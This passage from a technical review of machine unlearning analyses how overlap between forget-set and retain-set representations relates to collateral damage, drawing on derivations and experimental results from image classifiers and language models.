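Without weight decay, this is exactly the difference from retraining, because the original and retrained models agree on retained examples in this setting. Weight decay also shrinks the scores overall.

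The size of the projection depends on the number of dimensions in the span, $k$. If a retained vector points in a random direction in $d$ dimensions, each dimension holds $1/d$ of its squared length on average, so the span captures $k/d$. For Llama-3.1-8B, with $d=4096$, that is 0.2% when $k=8$ and 9.8% when $k=400$. This is the simplest argument for expecting the removal of low-rank capabilities to cause less collateral damage. In practice, $k$ has to be an effective rank because of noise.

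The projection measures how much of a retained example the updates can reach, not how much damage they do. For an update of fixed length, the expected squared change in a random retained score is $\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^2/d$, whatever the rank. Rank affects the expected damage only if a broader capability requires a larger total update. For example, if unlearning has to shift the score by $\delta$ on each of $k$ perpendicular forget vectors of length one, then $\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^2=k\delta^2$ and the expected damage is $\delta^2k/d$. That requirement is plausible, but it is an assumption about what counts as forgetting and doesn't follow from the geometry.

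### When rank gives the wrong answer

The $k/d$ formula also assumes that retained vectors point equally in all directions. To drop this assumption, let $M$ be the average of $x_qx_q^\top$ over the retain set, and let $u_1,\dots,u_k$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the forget set. The average squared projection is then

$$\sum_{i=1}^k u_i^\top M u_i .$$

Each term is the average squared length that retained examples have along one forget direction. Rank sets only the number of terms.

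Suppose every retained vector has length one, with 30% of its squared length on one shared direction and the rest spread over 2,000 others. Capability A has rank 1 and lies on the shared direction. Capability B has rank 100 and uses only directions in which no retained vector has a component.

| Capability | Rank | Predicted by $k/d$ | Actual average squared projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.02% | 30% |
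| B | 100 | 2.4% | 0% |

Rank predicts the wrong order of collateral damage for these two capabilities. For the same shift in the forget scores, removing A damages everything else, while removing B causes no other damage.

Real networks have dominant directions. *Catastrophic Forgetting is Low-Rank* (Hidekel and Raviv, 2026), a study of how training on a new task damages performance on an old one, found that a single direction held 65–69% of the squared length of a pretrained network's image features. Language models seem less extreme. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the largest coordinate of the hidden state accounts for about 9% of the variance on average, and the top five for about 19%. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, equal shares would be about 0.02% each.

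Experiments that delete parts of the hidden state show how much this unevenness matters. In *Embracing Anisotropy* (2026), masking the most critical coordinate of Qwen-3-8b cut performance by 51.3% on average, while masking most other coordinates had little effect. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found that removing a few high-variance coordinates from the last layer changed predictions greatly, whereas removing the same number of random ones never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%.

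Erasing the same number of directions can also harm some skills much more than others. *Refit the Probe* (2026) erased up to 256 random directions from layers 768 wide in the small model Pythia-160M. Performance fell by 2.4% on parity (whether a count is odd or even) and by 42% on a bracket-matching task. These experiments show that the number of directions erased is a poor guide to damage, though none of them is unlearning, since they delete activity while the model runs and leave its weights alone.

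An overlap measure based only on centred vectors can miss some collateral damage entirely. The inner products in these derivations use raw vectors, while a covariance matrix subtracts the mean first. If every text has the same nonzero component along some direction, that direction disappears from the covariance spectrum, but gradient ascent along it would still change every score.

### What a retain term changes

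Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, work out exactly how the retain-set training in gradient difference changes the result for linear regression. The plain inner product gives way to

$$x_q^\top H_r^{-1}x_f,\qquad H_r=\frac1n\sum_{x\in D_r}xx^\top+\lambda I ,$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay. The inverse shrinks the directions that retained data use heavily. Moving the weights along those directions would raise the retain loss, so the update shifts towards directions that retained data use less.

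For a single forget example, this reweighted update produces the smallest possible sum of change to retained scores and weight-decay penalty for a given shift in the forget score. Suppose that half of the forget vector's squared length lies on a shared direction, where retained examples have an average squared component of 0.3, and half on a rarely used one, where they have 0.001. Shifting the forget score by 1 with plain gradient ascent changes retained scores by an average squared amount of about 0.15. The reweighted update reduces that to 0.002 for the same shift, by working almost entirely through the rarely used direction. If the forget vector lay wholly on the shared direction, the figure would be 0.3 for both methods. A retain term therefore helps only to the extent that the forget set has directions that retained examples rarely use.

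Without such directions, combining ascent and descent can be worse than doing nothing. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) shows this in a simplified logistic regression. Suppose 100 of 900 retained examples and 5 of 100 forget examples use a certain feature, always with the same sign. In the paper's solution, the weight $w$ on that feature satisfies $we^w=z$. With a weight decay of 0.1, $z$ is 1.05 for the original model, 1.11 after retraining and 0.61 after ascent and descent together. The weight should rise from 0.59 to 0.61, because the feature is slightly more common in the remaining data, but ascent and descent together lower it to 0.41. This happens because the combined loss averages each set separately, so one forget example counts as much as nine retained ones, in the opposite direction.

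### Why fine-tuning repairs retained examples but not their neighbours

Dolgova and Stich also analyse random labelling combined with training on the full retain set. They prove that, after long training with vanishing weight decay, the model's average scores on retained examples match those of the retrained model, but the model can still get new examples wrong.

A case with two features shows why geometry affects collateral damage. The retained example is at (1, 0), the forget example is at (0.6, 0.8), and fitting the retained label requires a score of 2. Retraining on the retained example alone gives the smallest weights that fit it, (2, 0). Unlearning with coin-flip labels on the forget example also requires a probability of one half there, which means a score of 0, and the only weights that produce both scores are (2, −1.5). Both models give the retained example a score of exactly 2.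 But a new example halfway between the two in angle, at (0.89, 0.45), scores 1.79 in the retrained model and 1.12 in the unlearned one, so confidence drops from 86% to 75%.

The retained example determines only the first weight, and the random labels determine the second, which causes an error on any new example with a component in that second dimension. In general, the leftover error on a new example is the score that the retrained model would give to the example's forget-set component. Testing an unlearned model on its retain set would miss this damage, so a good test needs new examples close to the forget set.

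### Experiments on images

Simulations matched the theory. Dolgova and Stich deleted one point from a linear regression with 5,000 points and 10 features, and one from a logistic regression with 15 points and 20 features. In both, damage rose with alignment to the deleted point. They then trained a classifier on the MNIST handwritten digits and removed the digit 9, averaging over ten repeats. Digits with representations closer to those of 9 lost more accuracy, whether the removal used gradient ascent or random labels, though this trend is based on only nine remaining classes.

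The main experiment used CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs. Dolgova and Stich removed half of the "couch" images from a ResNet-56 network, so a good method had to keep recognising the other half. These are image classes, neither facts nor skills in the sense used for language models. All figures are accuracies in per cent, averaged over five runs:

| Method | Forget-set couches | All retained images | Retained couches | Test couches |
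|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 47.4 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 49.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 68.6 | 98.6 | 66.6 | 31.0 |
| Influence unlearning | 70.6 | 99.6 | 74.6 | 32.0 |
| Random labels | 73.2 | 94.6 | 88.2 | 50.2 |
| Retain-set fine-tuning only | 79.0 | 94.1 | 95.2 | 58.6 |
| Local teacher | 53.4 | 99.4 | 97.4 | 43.0 |

Gradient ascent lowered accuracy by 33 points on retained couches but by only 1.3 points on retained images overall. Influence unlearning, which estimates the forget set's effect on the weights and subtracts it, looked nearly perfect on the overall score but lowered accuracy on couches by 25 points. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone serves as a control because it never uses the forget images. It lowered accuracy slightly less on couches than on other images, so the concentrated damage to couches seems to come from the forget-set updates. The methods differed in how much they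 made the model forget, but comparing couches with other images within each method avoids that problem.

Gradient ascent reduced accuracy disproportionately on the retained couches, but most of the newly misclassified images were not couches. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, and the retained couches were 250 of the 49,750 retained images. They account for about 13% of the lost accuracy, which is 25 times their share of the images.

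The same pattern appeared in five other classes, where removing half the images with gradient ascent lowered accuracy on the retained images by 28 to 43 points. When Dolgova and Stich removed 90% of the couch images, accuracy on the remaining ones was 32.4% after gradient ascent, compared with 98.8% after retraining.

Couches share a label as well as a region of representation space, and a method that lowered every "couch" score would produce much of this table. Dolgova and Stich therefore also sorted images by their cosine similarity to the average forget-set couch, measured in the model before unlearning. Damage rose with similarity on both retained and test images. They judged the most affected neighbourhood to be about 1,000 retained images, at least 750 of which cannot have been couches, so the label is unlikely to explain everything. *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*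 (2026) also describes retained samples strongly correlated with the forget set as especially vulnerable. This evidence is all correlational, whereas Wybitul and colleagues vary the overlap itself in an experiment.

The method in the last row of the table tests the explanation for why fine-tuning falls short. It replaces the random labels with the predictions of a "local teacher", a small network trained on the 1,000 retained images most similar to the forget set. When Dolgova and Stich trained the teacher on random retained images instead, it correctly classified only 0.3% of forget-set couches, against 47.4% for the retrained model. The model trained with these poor labels still scored 97.6% on retained couches, as high as with the local teacher. On test couches it scored 37.6%, compared with 43.0% with the local teacher and 49.6% after retraining.

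Bad targets spared the retained images and harmed new ones, as the theory predicts. The support is modest because test scores varied by four to six points between runs. The plain random-label run also doesn't fit the theory, since it scored the same as the retrained model on test couches and worse on retained ones.

### Where the linear argument breaks down

The derivations assume that features stay fixed while the weights change, and Hidekel and Raviv show how much this assumption matters. They use a similar formula to predict, before training on a new task, how outputs on the old task will change. When they froze a pretrained network and trained only a linear output layer, the predicted and actual changes pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine of at least 0.99. When they trained the whole network, the overlap between two tasks had a rank correlation of 0.88 with forgetting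 on MNIST but only 0.36 on CIFAR-10. The directions most at risk also rotated, by an average of 26° on MNIST and 34° on CIFAR-10. RMU is designed to change hidden states, so the fixed-feature argument doesn't apply to it.

Overlap alone also didn't explain which outputs changed. On MNIST, the actual change was concentrated in few directions, with a participation ratio of 1.6. When Hidekel and Raviv kept the overlaps but replaced the errors that the new task had to correct with random numbers of the same total size, the participation ratio of the predicted change rose to 123. The effect of an update therefore depends on the errors it corrects as well as the directions it shares with other knowledge.

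In a deep network, scores are not linear in the weights. For one small training step, *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses a formula by Ren and Sutherland that replaces the inner product of two representations with an inner product of gradients, which measure how each output changes with each weight. The two inner products agree when training changes only the output layer. Otherwise, training on one text can have little effect on another even if their representations are similar at one layer. The gradients also change during training, but according to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), Ren and Sutherland found that one example's relative influence on others stays roughly stable when language models are fine-tuned.

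The approximation holds only for small updates. Zhao and colleagues tested their formula on MNIST and on frozen CIFAR-10 features, using solutions that differed very little from the retrained model. For gradient difference, NPO and a variant of NPO, the predicted changes on retained images correlated with the actual changes at 0.72 to 0.97. For pure gradient ascent run to convergence, the predictions were useless. This failure doesn't contradict Dolgova and Stich's result, because they stop gradient ascent after five passes through the forget set, but it suggests that the original model's geometry becomes less informative as a run continues.

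Two further effects come from the loss. Language models divide a fixed total of probability among possible tokens, so lowering the probability of one answer must raise that of others. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) describes how that probability moves towards answers the model already favours, which may have little to do with proximity to the forget set. *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (2025) proves that if a model fits its training data perfectly, the forget-set gradient is zero and gradient ascent does nothing. This may be why gradient ascent failed when Dolgova and Stich tried to remove half the 9s from a small vision transformer trained on photographs of house numbers. The model still classified 100% of the forget set correctly.

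Zhao and colleagues found a weaker version of the effect in a language model. Before unlearning facts about TOFU's fictitious authors from Llama-3.2-1B, they scored each retained example with a rough approximation of the reweighted inner product. The scores had rank correlations of 0.26 to 0.49 with how much the model's outputs on each example later changed. Each example's loss or gradient size, neither of which measures overlap, predicted the change about as well.

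## Does overlap with retained knowledge cause collateral damage?

Dolgova and Stich found that models lost the most accuracy on the retained images closest to the forget set, but those images often shared a label with images in the forget set. Testing whether overlap itself causes the damage requires changing the overlap while keeping everything else the same. Experimenters can change the overlap by changing the data, the unlearning method or the model, and early experiments changed the data.

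### Different forget sets, same model

Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, a different group from the one behind *Loss is Not Behavior*, proposed an entanglement score for image classifiers. They ran every training image through the original model, before any unlearning, and kept its representation at the last layer before the output. Let $\mu_f$ and $\mu_r$ be the average representations of the forget and retain sets, $\mu$ the average over all the data, and $V_f$ and $V_r$ the representational variances of the two sets. The score is

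$$ES=\frac{V_r+V_f}{\tfrac12\left(\lVert\mu_r-\mu\rVert^2+\lVert\mu_f-\mu\rVert^2\right)}.$$

The numerator measures how widely each set spreads around its own centre. The denominator measures how far the two centres lie from the centre of all the data. Two widely spread sets with nearby centres therefore get a high score.

The score depends on the distance between the two sets' centres, but sets can be separate in other ways. If the forget set formed a ring around a disc of retained examples, the centres would coincide and the score would be infinite, even though no forget example would lie among the retained ones.

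To vary the score, Zhao and colleagues ranked all the images by their distance from the overall centre. The 3,000 furthest images became the low-overlap forget set, and images closer to the centre made up the medium- and high-overlap sets. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs, the average scores for the low, medium and high sets were 310, 1,077 and 1,612. Even the lowest score means heavy overlap. With 3,000 forget images out of 45,000, the distance between the two centres is only about 12% of the typical spread at a score of 310, and about 5% at 1,612.

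They graded each run by comparing it with a model retrained without the forget set. The grade is $(1-d_f)(1-d_r)(1-d_t)$, where each $d$ is the absolute difference in accuracy between the two models on the forget, retain or test images. A perfect match gets 1. Every method got a lower grade on the high-overlap set than on the low-overlap one, on CIFAR-10 and on two harder datasets. The CIFAR-10 results, with accuracies in per cent, were:

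| Method | Grade, low / high overlap | Forget accuracy, low / high | Retain accuracy, low / high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 1 / 1 | 95.1 / 77.3 | 100 / 100 |
| No unlearning | 0.94 / 0.76 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Retain-set fine-tuning | 0.95 / 0.91 | 98.5 / 81.3 | 99.7 / 98.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.93 / 0.77 | 99.8 / 96.8 | 99.9 / 97.9 |
| SalUn | 0.78 / 0.62 | 88.4 / 40.7 | 91.4 / 100 |
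| Random labels | 0.77 / 0.44 | 81.1 / 31.7 | 95.4 / 91.9 |

Zhao and colleagues had predicted this pattern because they expected that erasing an entangled forget set would accidentally erase retained knowledge. The separate accuracies give that explanation little support. The grade also fell for the original model, which had no collateral damage because it had not undergone unlearning. It fell because there was more to forget in the high-overlap set, where the retrained model got only 77% of the images right, compared with 95% in the low-overlap set. Images near the centre of all the data probably lie between classes, which makes them hard to classify without having seen them in training. These images were also more memorized on average.

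Retain accuracy hardly followed overlap. SalUn relabels the forget images and updates only the weights that matter most to them. Its retain accuracy was nearly 100% at high overlap and 91% at low overlap, which doesn't fit Zhao and colleagues' suggestion that such methods do badly at high overlap because a wrong label spreads to retained neighbours. SalUn's grade dropped because it forgot too much, getting 41% of the forget images right when the retrained model got 77%.

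CIFAR-100 fits the explanation a little better. Between the low and medium sets, retain accuracy fell from 86% to 77% with random labels and from 92% to 87% with gradient ascent. Accuracy on the forget set also fell by six to nine points, so some of the extra damage may have come from extra forgetting.

No comparison between these forget sets can isolate the effect of overlap. The model stayed fixed, so the only way to get more overlap was to choose different images, and those images also differed in difficulty and memorization.

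### Different models, same data

Wybitul and colleagues avoided this problem in September 2026 by keeping the data and the unlearning methods fixed and changing the model. They trained six language models with the same architecture on the same 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, about 3.7% of which were biology. The only planned difference between the models was how strongly training separated biology from everything else.

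The separation came from a training procedure called selective gradient masking. In each of the 16 layers, the researchers reserved a small part of the network for biology: one of 32 attention heads, and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in the block that processes each token. Training then treated text in three ways:

- Biology articles updated only the reserved parameters.
- For a random 10% of other text, the reserved parameters were off, so the rest of the network had to manage without them.
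- The remaining 90% of other text updated the whole network as usual.

Each model began with ordinary training and switched to this procedure for the last $p$ per cent of steps, with $p$ set to 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100. The procedure's inventors delete the reserved parameters afterwards to remove the unwanted topic, but Wybitul and colleagues left them in place and ran the unlearning methods without any information about them.

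Before unlearning, they compared 1,024 excerpts from each domain using three measures. The first was the entanglement score of Zhao and colleagues. The second, maximum mean discrepancy, maps the points into a space where two clouds that differ in shape also have different averages, then measures the distance between those averages. The third, the sliced Wasserstein distance, projects both clouds onto 512 random directions and measures how far the points of one would have to move to match the other. By all three measures, biology moved away from the other subjects as $p$ increased, with the largest jump between 40% and 60%.

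They then applied three unlearning methods: weighted gradient ascent (WGA), weight divergence regularization (WDR) and RMU. WGA is a form of gradient difference that gives the most weight to tokens the model predicts confidently. WDR trains on retained text while driving the model's weights away from their original values, and its loss uses no biology text. For each model and method, the researchers tried four to six settings with five random seeds, and compared the damage at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. The table compares the most separated models ($p\ge60\%$) with the ordinary one ($p=0$). "Adjacent" means medicine, chemistry and earth science, which the unlearning methods never trained on.

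| Method | Damage to retained subjects | Damage to adjacent subjects |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times lower | About 4 times lower |
| WDR | About 1.3 times lower, with overlapping standard errors | Same order of models, with overlapping standard errors |
| RMU | About 4 times lower | No clear order |

This is the most direct evidence so far that overlap matters for removing a topic, but the choice of method matters much more. RMU did about a hundredth as much damage to retained subjects as WDR, so it did far less harm on the most entangled model than WDR did on the most separated one. Damage this small may explain why RMU's results on adjacent subjects showed no order.

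### Is overlap really the cause?

Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change overlap alone, because their training procedure also concentrates biology in a few parameters. Gradient ascent on biology text might then mostly change those parameters, which the rest of the network had been trained to work without. Performance on other subjects would then fall little, even if the representations of biology and other text overlapped completely. The concentration would protect the retained knowledge, and the separation measured at the last layer would be a by-product of it.

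Separating these explanations would require a model with biology knowledge concentrated in a few parameters but with overlapping representations, or the reverse, and none of the six models fits either description. RMU offers a partial check because it updated only the token-processing blocks in layers 5 to 7, so it could not change the reserved attention heads. The damage it caused still fell about fourfold. But those blocks also contain reserved units, so concentration could still explain the result.

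The six values of $p$ also provide weaker evidence of a graded effect than it might seem. The models form two groups, $p\le40\%$ and $p\ge60\%$, and damage under WGA splits the same way, which fits a threshold as well as a steady relationship. Even if training had no effect on damage, the three most separated models would show the least damage by chance one time in twenty. The five random seeds don't reduce that risk because they repeat only the unlearning, not the original training.

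The $p=20\%$ model is an exception to this pattern. Under RMU, it did about as well as the most separated group, although its representations were still in the entangled group. This could be noise in very small numbers, or some other effect of the training procedure may protect retained knowledge before the representations separate.

An experiment with different side effects makes the causal claim more plausible. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) adds a loss called CLReg that acts directly on representations and reserves no parameters. CLReg pulls together the representations of each forget text and its paraphrase, with some activations randomly dropped from each, and pushes them away from the representations of retained texts. A small training step moves a forget representation $a$ in the direction $p-n$, where $p$ is the representation of the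 text's other version and $n$ is that of a retained text, which lowers the similarity between $a$ and $n$.

Tang and Khanna tested CLReg, a loss term designed to separate the forget and retain sets, by adding it to five unlearning methods on the TOFU, WMDP and MUSE benchmarks. MUSE uses news articles and Harry Potter books. The combined score for forgetting and retention improved in all 25 comparisons. In one of them, a measure of entanglement after unlearning fell from 92.2 to 11.1, which is expected given the purpose of the term. Adding the term also changes the unlearning method, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of entanglement.

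In their more informative test, they first separated the representations without a forgetting objective, then ran an unmodified unlearning method on the result. Unlearning worked better than it did from the original model. The experiment by Wybitul and colleagues also changed the starting model and kept the method fixed, but it reserved a set of parameters for the forget set, which this one did not. The first stage did train on the forget set, so it may have changed more than the overlap. If overlap were not the cause, the two results would need different alternative explanations, so together they make overlap a more likely explanation than either does alone, though neither experiment tested a skill.

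### Which retained facts suffer most?

Overlap between whole sets doesn't identify the individual facts at risk. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, studied this with RWKU, a benchmark for removing what a model knows about real people such as Stephen King. They measured how far each retained example lay from the forget set, using the Mahalanobis distance

$$d(x)=\sqrt{(h_x-\mu_f)^\top\Sigma_f^{-1}(h_x-\mu_f)},$$

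where $h_x$ is the example's representation and $\mu_f$ and $\Sigma_f$ are the mean and covariance of the forget set. The inverse covariance shrinks distances along directions in which the forget set itself varies widely. An example can therefore count as close because it lies near the forget set's centre or because it differs from that centre mainly in directions that the forget set already uses.

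The closer retained examples were to the forget set, the more the model's answers to them changed after unlearning, measured by word and phrase overlap with the original model's answers. This extends the result from image classifiers to facts in language models, with two qualifications. Xu and colleagues measured distance in a model they had already trained to refuse questions about the forget set, so the measurement came before the main unlearning run but after a first step towards it. They also chose Mahalanobis distance because it separated forget examples from retained ones better than Euclidean or cosine distance did, which doesn't show that it predicts damage better.

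Their benchmark scores also show that the damage was local. NPO lowered the score on questions about closely related knowledge from 87.6 to 72.1, and MMLU accuracy from 63.3% to 62.8%. The two tests are scored differently, so the drops are not strictly comparable. But all 15 unlearning runs in that comparison lowered the score on related questions by at least six points, and none changed MMLU accuracy by more than one point.

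On a sample from the benchmark, the distances changed by only 1.1% on average during training, and the rankings of retained examples at different steps had a correlation of 0.998. By contrast, the directions most at risk in Hidekel and Raviv's experiments rotated considerably during training. A ranking of neighbours may be more stable than the directions, at least when an unlearning method changes a model gently. The ranking is unlikely to be as stable under a method such as RMU, which moves representations on purpose.

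### Protecting the neighbours

If damage concentrates near the forget set, one remedy is to protect that region more. Xu and colleagues trained more often on the retained examples nearest the forget set, with a weight that fell steadily with distance rank. This raised the score on related questions from 61.6 to 67.7 in a version of their method that used the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, and left forgetting almost unchanged. With another algorithm, GRPO, the score rose from 65.3 to 71.1. The damage is therefore partly avoidable, though both models still scored far below the original model's 87.6.

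*Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* treats neighbours as a separate problem. It divides the retain set into an adjacent part, which is closely related to the forget set, and a remote part, which contains everything else. In one experiment, a classifier sorted the 100 kinds of images in CIFAR-100 into 20 broad classes, and the task was to forget aquarium fish while still recognising the other four kinds of fish. Test accuracies in per cent were:

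| Method | Aquarium fish (forget) | Other fish (adjacent) | Everything else (remote) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90.0 | 80.0 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 56.0 | 59.0 | 80.6 |
| SalUn | 3.0 | 34.9 | 71.8 |
| DELETE | 0.7 | 2.8 | 82.1 |
| Two-stage method | 2.3 | 78.2 | 81.1 |

DELETE, an earlier method designed to remove whole classes, almost wiped out the model's ability to recognise any fish. Averaged over all retained images, the model's accuracy after DELETE would still be about 79%, compared with 85% originally. All five kinds of fish share the output label "fish", so a model that simply stopped giving that answer would produce the same result. The adjacent set is defined by labels rather than measured distance, so this is weak evidence about geometry.

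The two-stage method first raises the loss on the forget set while holding the loss on remote examples at its original value. It then retrains on the adjacent examples, after removing from each update the components that would change the forget or remote loss. At first, this second stage led the model to recognise many aquarium fish again. The average loss on the forget set stayed constant, but the loss fell on images that resembled other fish and rose on the rest. The researchers therefore added a penalty for changing the distribution of losses as a whole. The penalty reduced accuracy on the forget set's training images from about 19% to zero, but it also reduced accuracy on other fish from 87% to 78%. Better optimisation greatly reduced the conflict between forgetting and retention, but did not remove it.

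The two-stage method did more collateral damage in a harder case, a set of celebrity portraits in which the forget and adjacent images differed only in whether the person was young or wore glasses. The model still got 25% of the forget images right afterwards, and its accuracy on the adjacent ones fell from 90% to 75%. Part of the difficulty comes from the goal, which was to make the model fail on the forget set rather than match a model retrained without it. A model retrained without aquarium fish might well recognise some of them as fish because it had seen the other four kinds.

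*Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2025) presents a method built around the possibility that overlap causes collateral damage. During unlearning, the method gives less weight to examples whose representations resemble the average retained text, on the assumption that a model retrained without the forget data would answer them correctly anyway. In a test that removed 5% of the fictional authors in TOFU, adding the method to NPO with retain-set training raised forget quality from 0.09 to 0.79 and general usefulness slightly, from 0.416 to 0.426. These gains can't be attributed to the overlap weighting alone, because the method also limits how far the loss may rise, using another language model's estimates of the retrained model's behaviour.

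Their assumption conflicts with Zhao and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, where the retrained model did worse on the high-overlap forget set. Both could be right, because an image near the average of ten classes is ambiguous, while a text near the average of similar texts is typical. If so, high overlap calls for more forgetting in the image setting and less in the text setting, and a developer would have to find out which case applies before using the overlap score to decide how strongly to unlearn.

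## Can collateral damage be forecast before unlearning is run?

To use geometry as a warning, a developer must be able to forecast the damage before unlearning starts, for a forget set nobody has tried to remove yet. Two groups have tried to build such a forecast for language models. One group measures only how spread out the forget set is, while the other also compares the forget set with the texts at risk. They seem to reach opposite conclusions about whether unlearning a spread-out forget set does more harm or less.

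### Variance of the forget set

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *UPCORE*, asked which properties of a forget set are associated with collateral damage. They grouped factual questions into topics and unlearned one topic at a time, for the same number of epochs (passes through the data). For each topic, they computed the variance of the questions' last-token representations at the model's penultimate layer. After unlearning, they scored the model with TOFU's "model utility", which combines several measures of performance on knowledge the model should keep.

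Unlearning topics with higher variance left the model with lower utility (Pearson correlation of −0.714). The original model's confidence in its answers was almost uncorrelated with the drop in utility (−0.021), as was the similarity between a topic's gradients and those of MMLU questions with the drop in MMLU accuracy (−0.020).

The appendix that gives these coefficients doesn't state how many topics they are based on. The main experiments used six topics as forget sets and a seventh as the retain set. With six topics, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of −0.714 runs from about −0.97 to 0.23, and a correlation of that size would need eight topics to reach the usual 5% significance threshold. The two null results are just as uncertain, since a coefficient of −0.02 from six topics is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between −0.8 and 0.8. The comparison therefore can't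 show that variance is a better predictor than gradients. *PrivUn* (2026), a study of private data, found that gradients were much better than representations at tracking which examples a model forgot together.

Runs with the same number of epochs can also produce different amounts of forgetting. To account for this, Patil and colleagues scored every checkpoint of a run. They plotted performance on retained knowledge against forgetting and measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is high if the model keeps its other knowledge while it forgets. Across topics, variance had correlations of −0.37 to −0.61 with five versions of this AUC. All five have the same sign as the original correlation but are weaker.

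### Pruning the outliers

If variance causes damage, a developer should be able to reduce the damage by removing the most unusual examples from the forget set before unlearning. UPCORE does this with an Isolation Forest, an algorithm that splits a cloud of points again and again, each time at a random value of a random coordinate. A point far from the others ends up alone after few splits. If $h(d)$ is the average number of splits needed to isolate point $d$, its anomaly score is

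$$s(d)=2^{-h(d)/c(n)},\qquad c(n)=2H(n-1)-\frac{2(n-1)}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of points and $H(i)=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1i$. The topics had around 400 questions each, which makes $c(n)$ about 11.1. A question isolated after 11 splits therefore scores about 0.5, and one isolated after five scores 0.73. Patil and colleagues dropped the 10% of questions with the highest scores and unlearned the rest.

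Removing outliers lowers the variance because variance is an average of squared distances from the centre. Suppose the pruned tenth have an average squared distance $m$ times that of the whole set. The variance of the remaining questions is then at most

$$V\,\frac{1-0.1m}{0.9}.$$

For $m=2$ that is a drop of at least 11%. Random pruning has $m=1$ on average and hardly changes the variance. The Isolation Forest doesn't directly select for large distances, but it lowered the variance in all six topics, and the variance fell almost linearly with the amount pruned.

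They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with gradient ascent, NPO and refusal training, which teaches the model to answer "I don't know". All three methods also trained on a retain set. The table shows results for gradient ascent after ten epochs on topics from CounterFact. All columns except the last show ROUGE scores, which measure word overlap with the correct answer from 0 to 1.

| Questions unlearned | Forget set | Retain set | Neighbouring facts | Real authors | World facts | Model utility |
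|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.997 | 0.546 | 0.820 | 1.000 | 0.872 | 0.433 |
| All | 0.018 | 0.381 | 0.144 | 0.669 | 0.446 | 0.182 |
| Random 90% | 0.011 | 0.411 | 0.104 | 0.724 | 0.499 | 0.211 |
| UPCORE's 90% | 0.017 | 0.430 | 0.190 | 0.706 | 0.528 | 0.350 |

Forgetting was nearly equal in the three unlearned models, so the comparison of damage is fair. UPCORE did better than random pruning on everything except real authors, but most of the gains were small, and the model still lost over three quarters of its score on neighbouring facts. The utility score improved much more than the separate scores, possibly because it is a harmonic mean, which drops sharply when any one component is low.

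UPCORE had a higher AUC than random pruning in all 15 CounterFact comparisons. The gain was 0.026 to 0.050 with gradient ascent, 0.044 to 0.101 with refusal and 0.048 to 0.106 with NPO. The gain was smaller on topics from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with longer answers, at 0.001 to 0.014 with gradient ascent, the only method tested there.

These gains show that the choice of pruned questions matters, but the effect of further pruning makes it less likely that variance is the reason. The AUC improved most with the first 10% pruned, dipped at 20% and stayed roughly level beyond 30%. If variance were the reason, the AUC should have kept improving, because variance keeps falling as the developer prunes more. Patil and colleagues explain that a smaller forget set also weakens forgetting, which the AUC includes.

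Two other outlier detectors also improved model utility slightly, from an AUC of 0.353 with random pruning to 0.358 and 0.366, while the Isolation Forest reached 0.387. On neighbouring facts, both did slightly worse than random pruning. Lower variance therefore isn't enough to protect neighbouring knowledge, unless these two detectors failed to lower it.

Pruning the forget set is useful only if the model also forgets the pruned questions. The ROUGE score on these questions fell from 1.00 to 0.053 with gradient ascent, 0.127 with refusal and 0.231 with NPO, even though they were not used in unlearning. Patil and colleagues call this positive transfer, but *Confess What You Know* (2026) gives a reason for caution. In its gradient ascent experiments, forget examples left out of the unlearning request degraded at the same rate as the retain set, which reflected general damage to the model.

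UPCORE's results don't fully fit that explanation. The model kept about 5% of its score on pruned questions, 23% on neighbouring facts and 61% on world facts, so some of the forgetting was probably specific to the topic. But a method that did less damage to neighbouring facts might also make the model forget less of what the developer had pruned.

### Forecasting damage to particular texts

A forget set's variance is a single number, so it can't indicate which retained knowledge is at risk. Su and colleagues instead tried to predict the damage that each forget set would do to each of many other sets of text. They divided WikiText articles into passages and sorted the passages into ten topics. They then drew 100 forget sets of 50 passages each, ten from every topic.

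The forget sets were not independent. The smallest topic had 202 passages, so two of its forget sets would share about 12 of their 50 passages on average. For a forecast that has to work on new topics, the effective sample size is closer to ten than to 100.

The researchers ran unlearning separately for each forget set on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using gradient ascent, NPO and UNDIAL. UNDIAL lowers the scores of the words to be forgotten in the model's own predictions, then trains the model to imitate the adjusted predictions. The researchers used the same settings for every forget set and measured damage by the rise in perplexity.

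Gradient ascent on Llama raised perplexity by an average factor of 5.20 on the forget set, 3.80 on other passages from the same topic and 2.42 on other topics. These averages correspond to damage ratios of roughly 0.8 for the same topic and 0.5 for other topics, where 0 means selective removal and 1 means damage equal to that on the forget set. In all six combinations of model and method, perplexity rose most on the forget set and least on other topics.

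The paper is less clear about how much the forget sets differed from one another, which a forecast has to predict. It gives a 2.15-fold spread across the 100 forget sets with gradient ascent on Llama. But 2.15 is also the ratio of 5.20 to 2.42, which the paper reports as the spread between the forget set and other topics, so one of the two figures may be a mistake.

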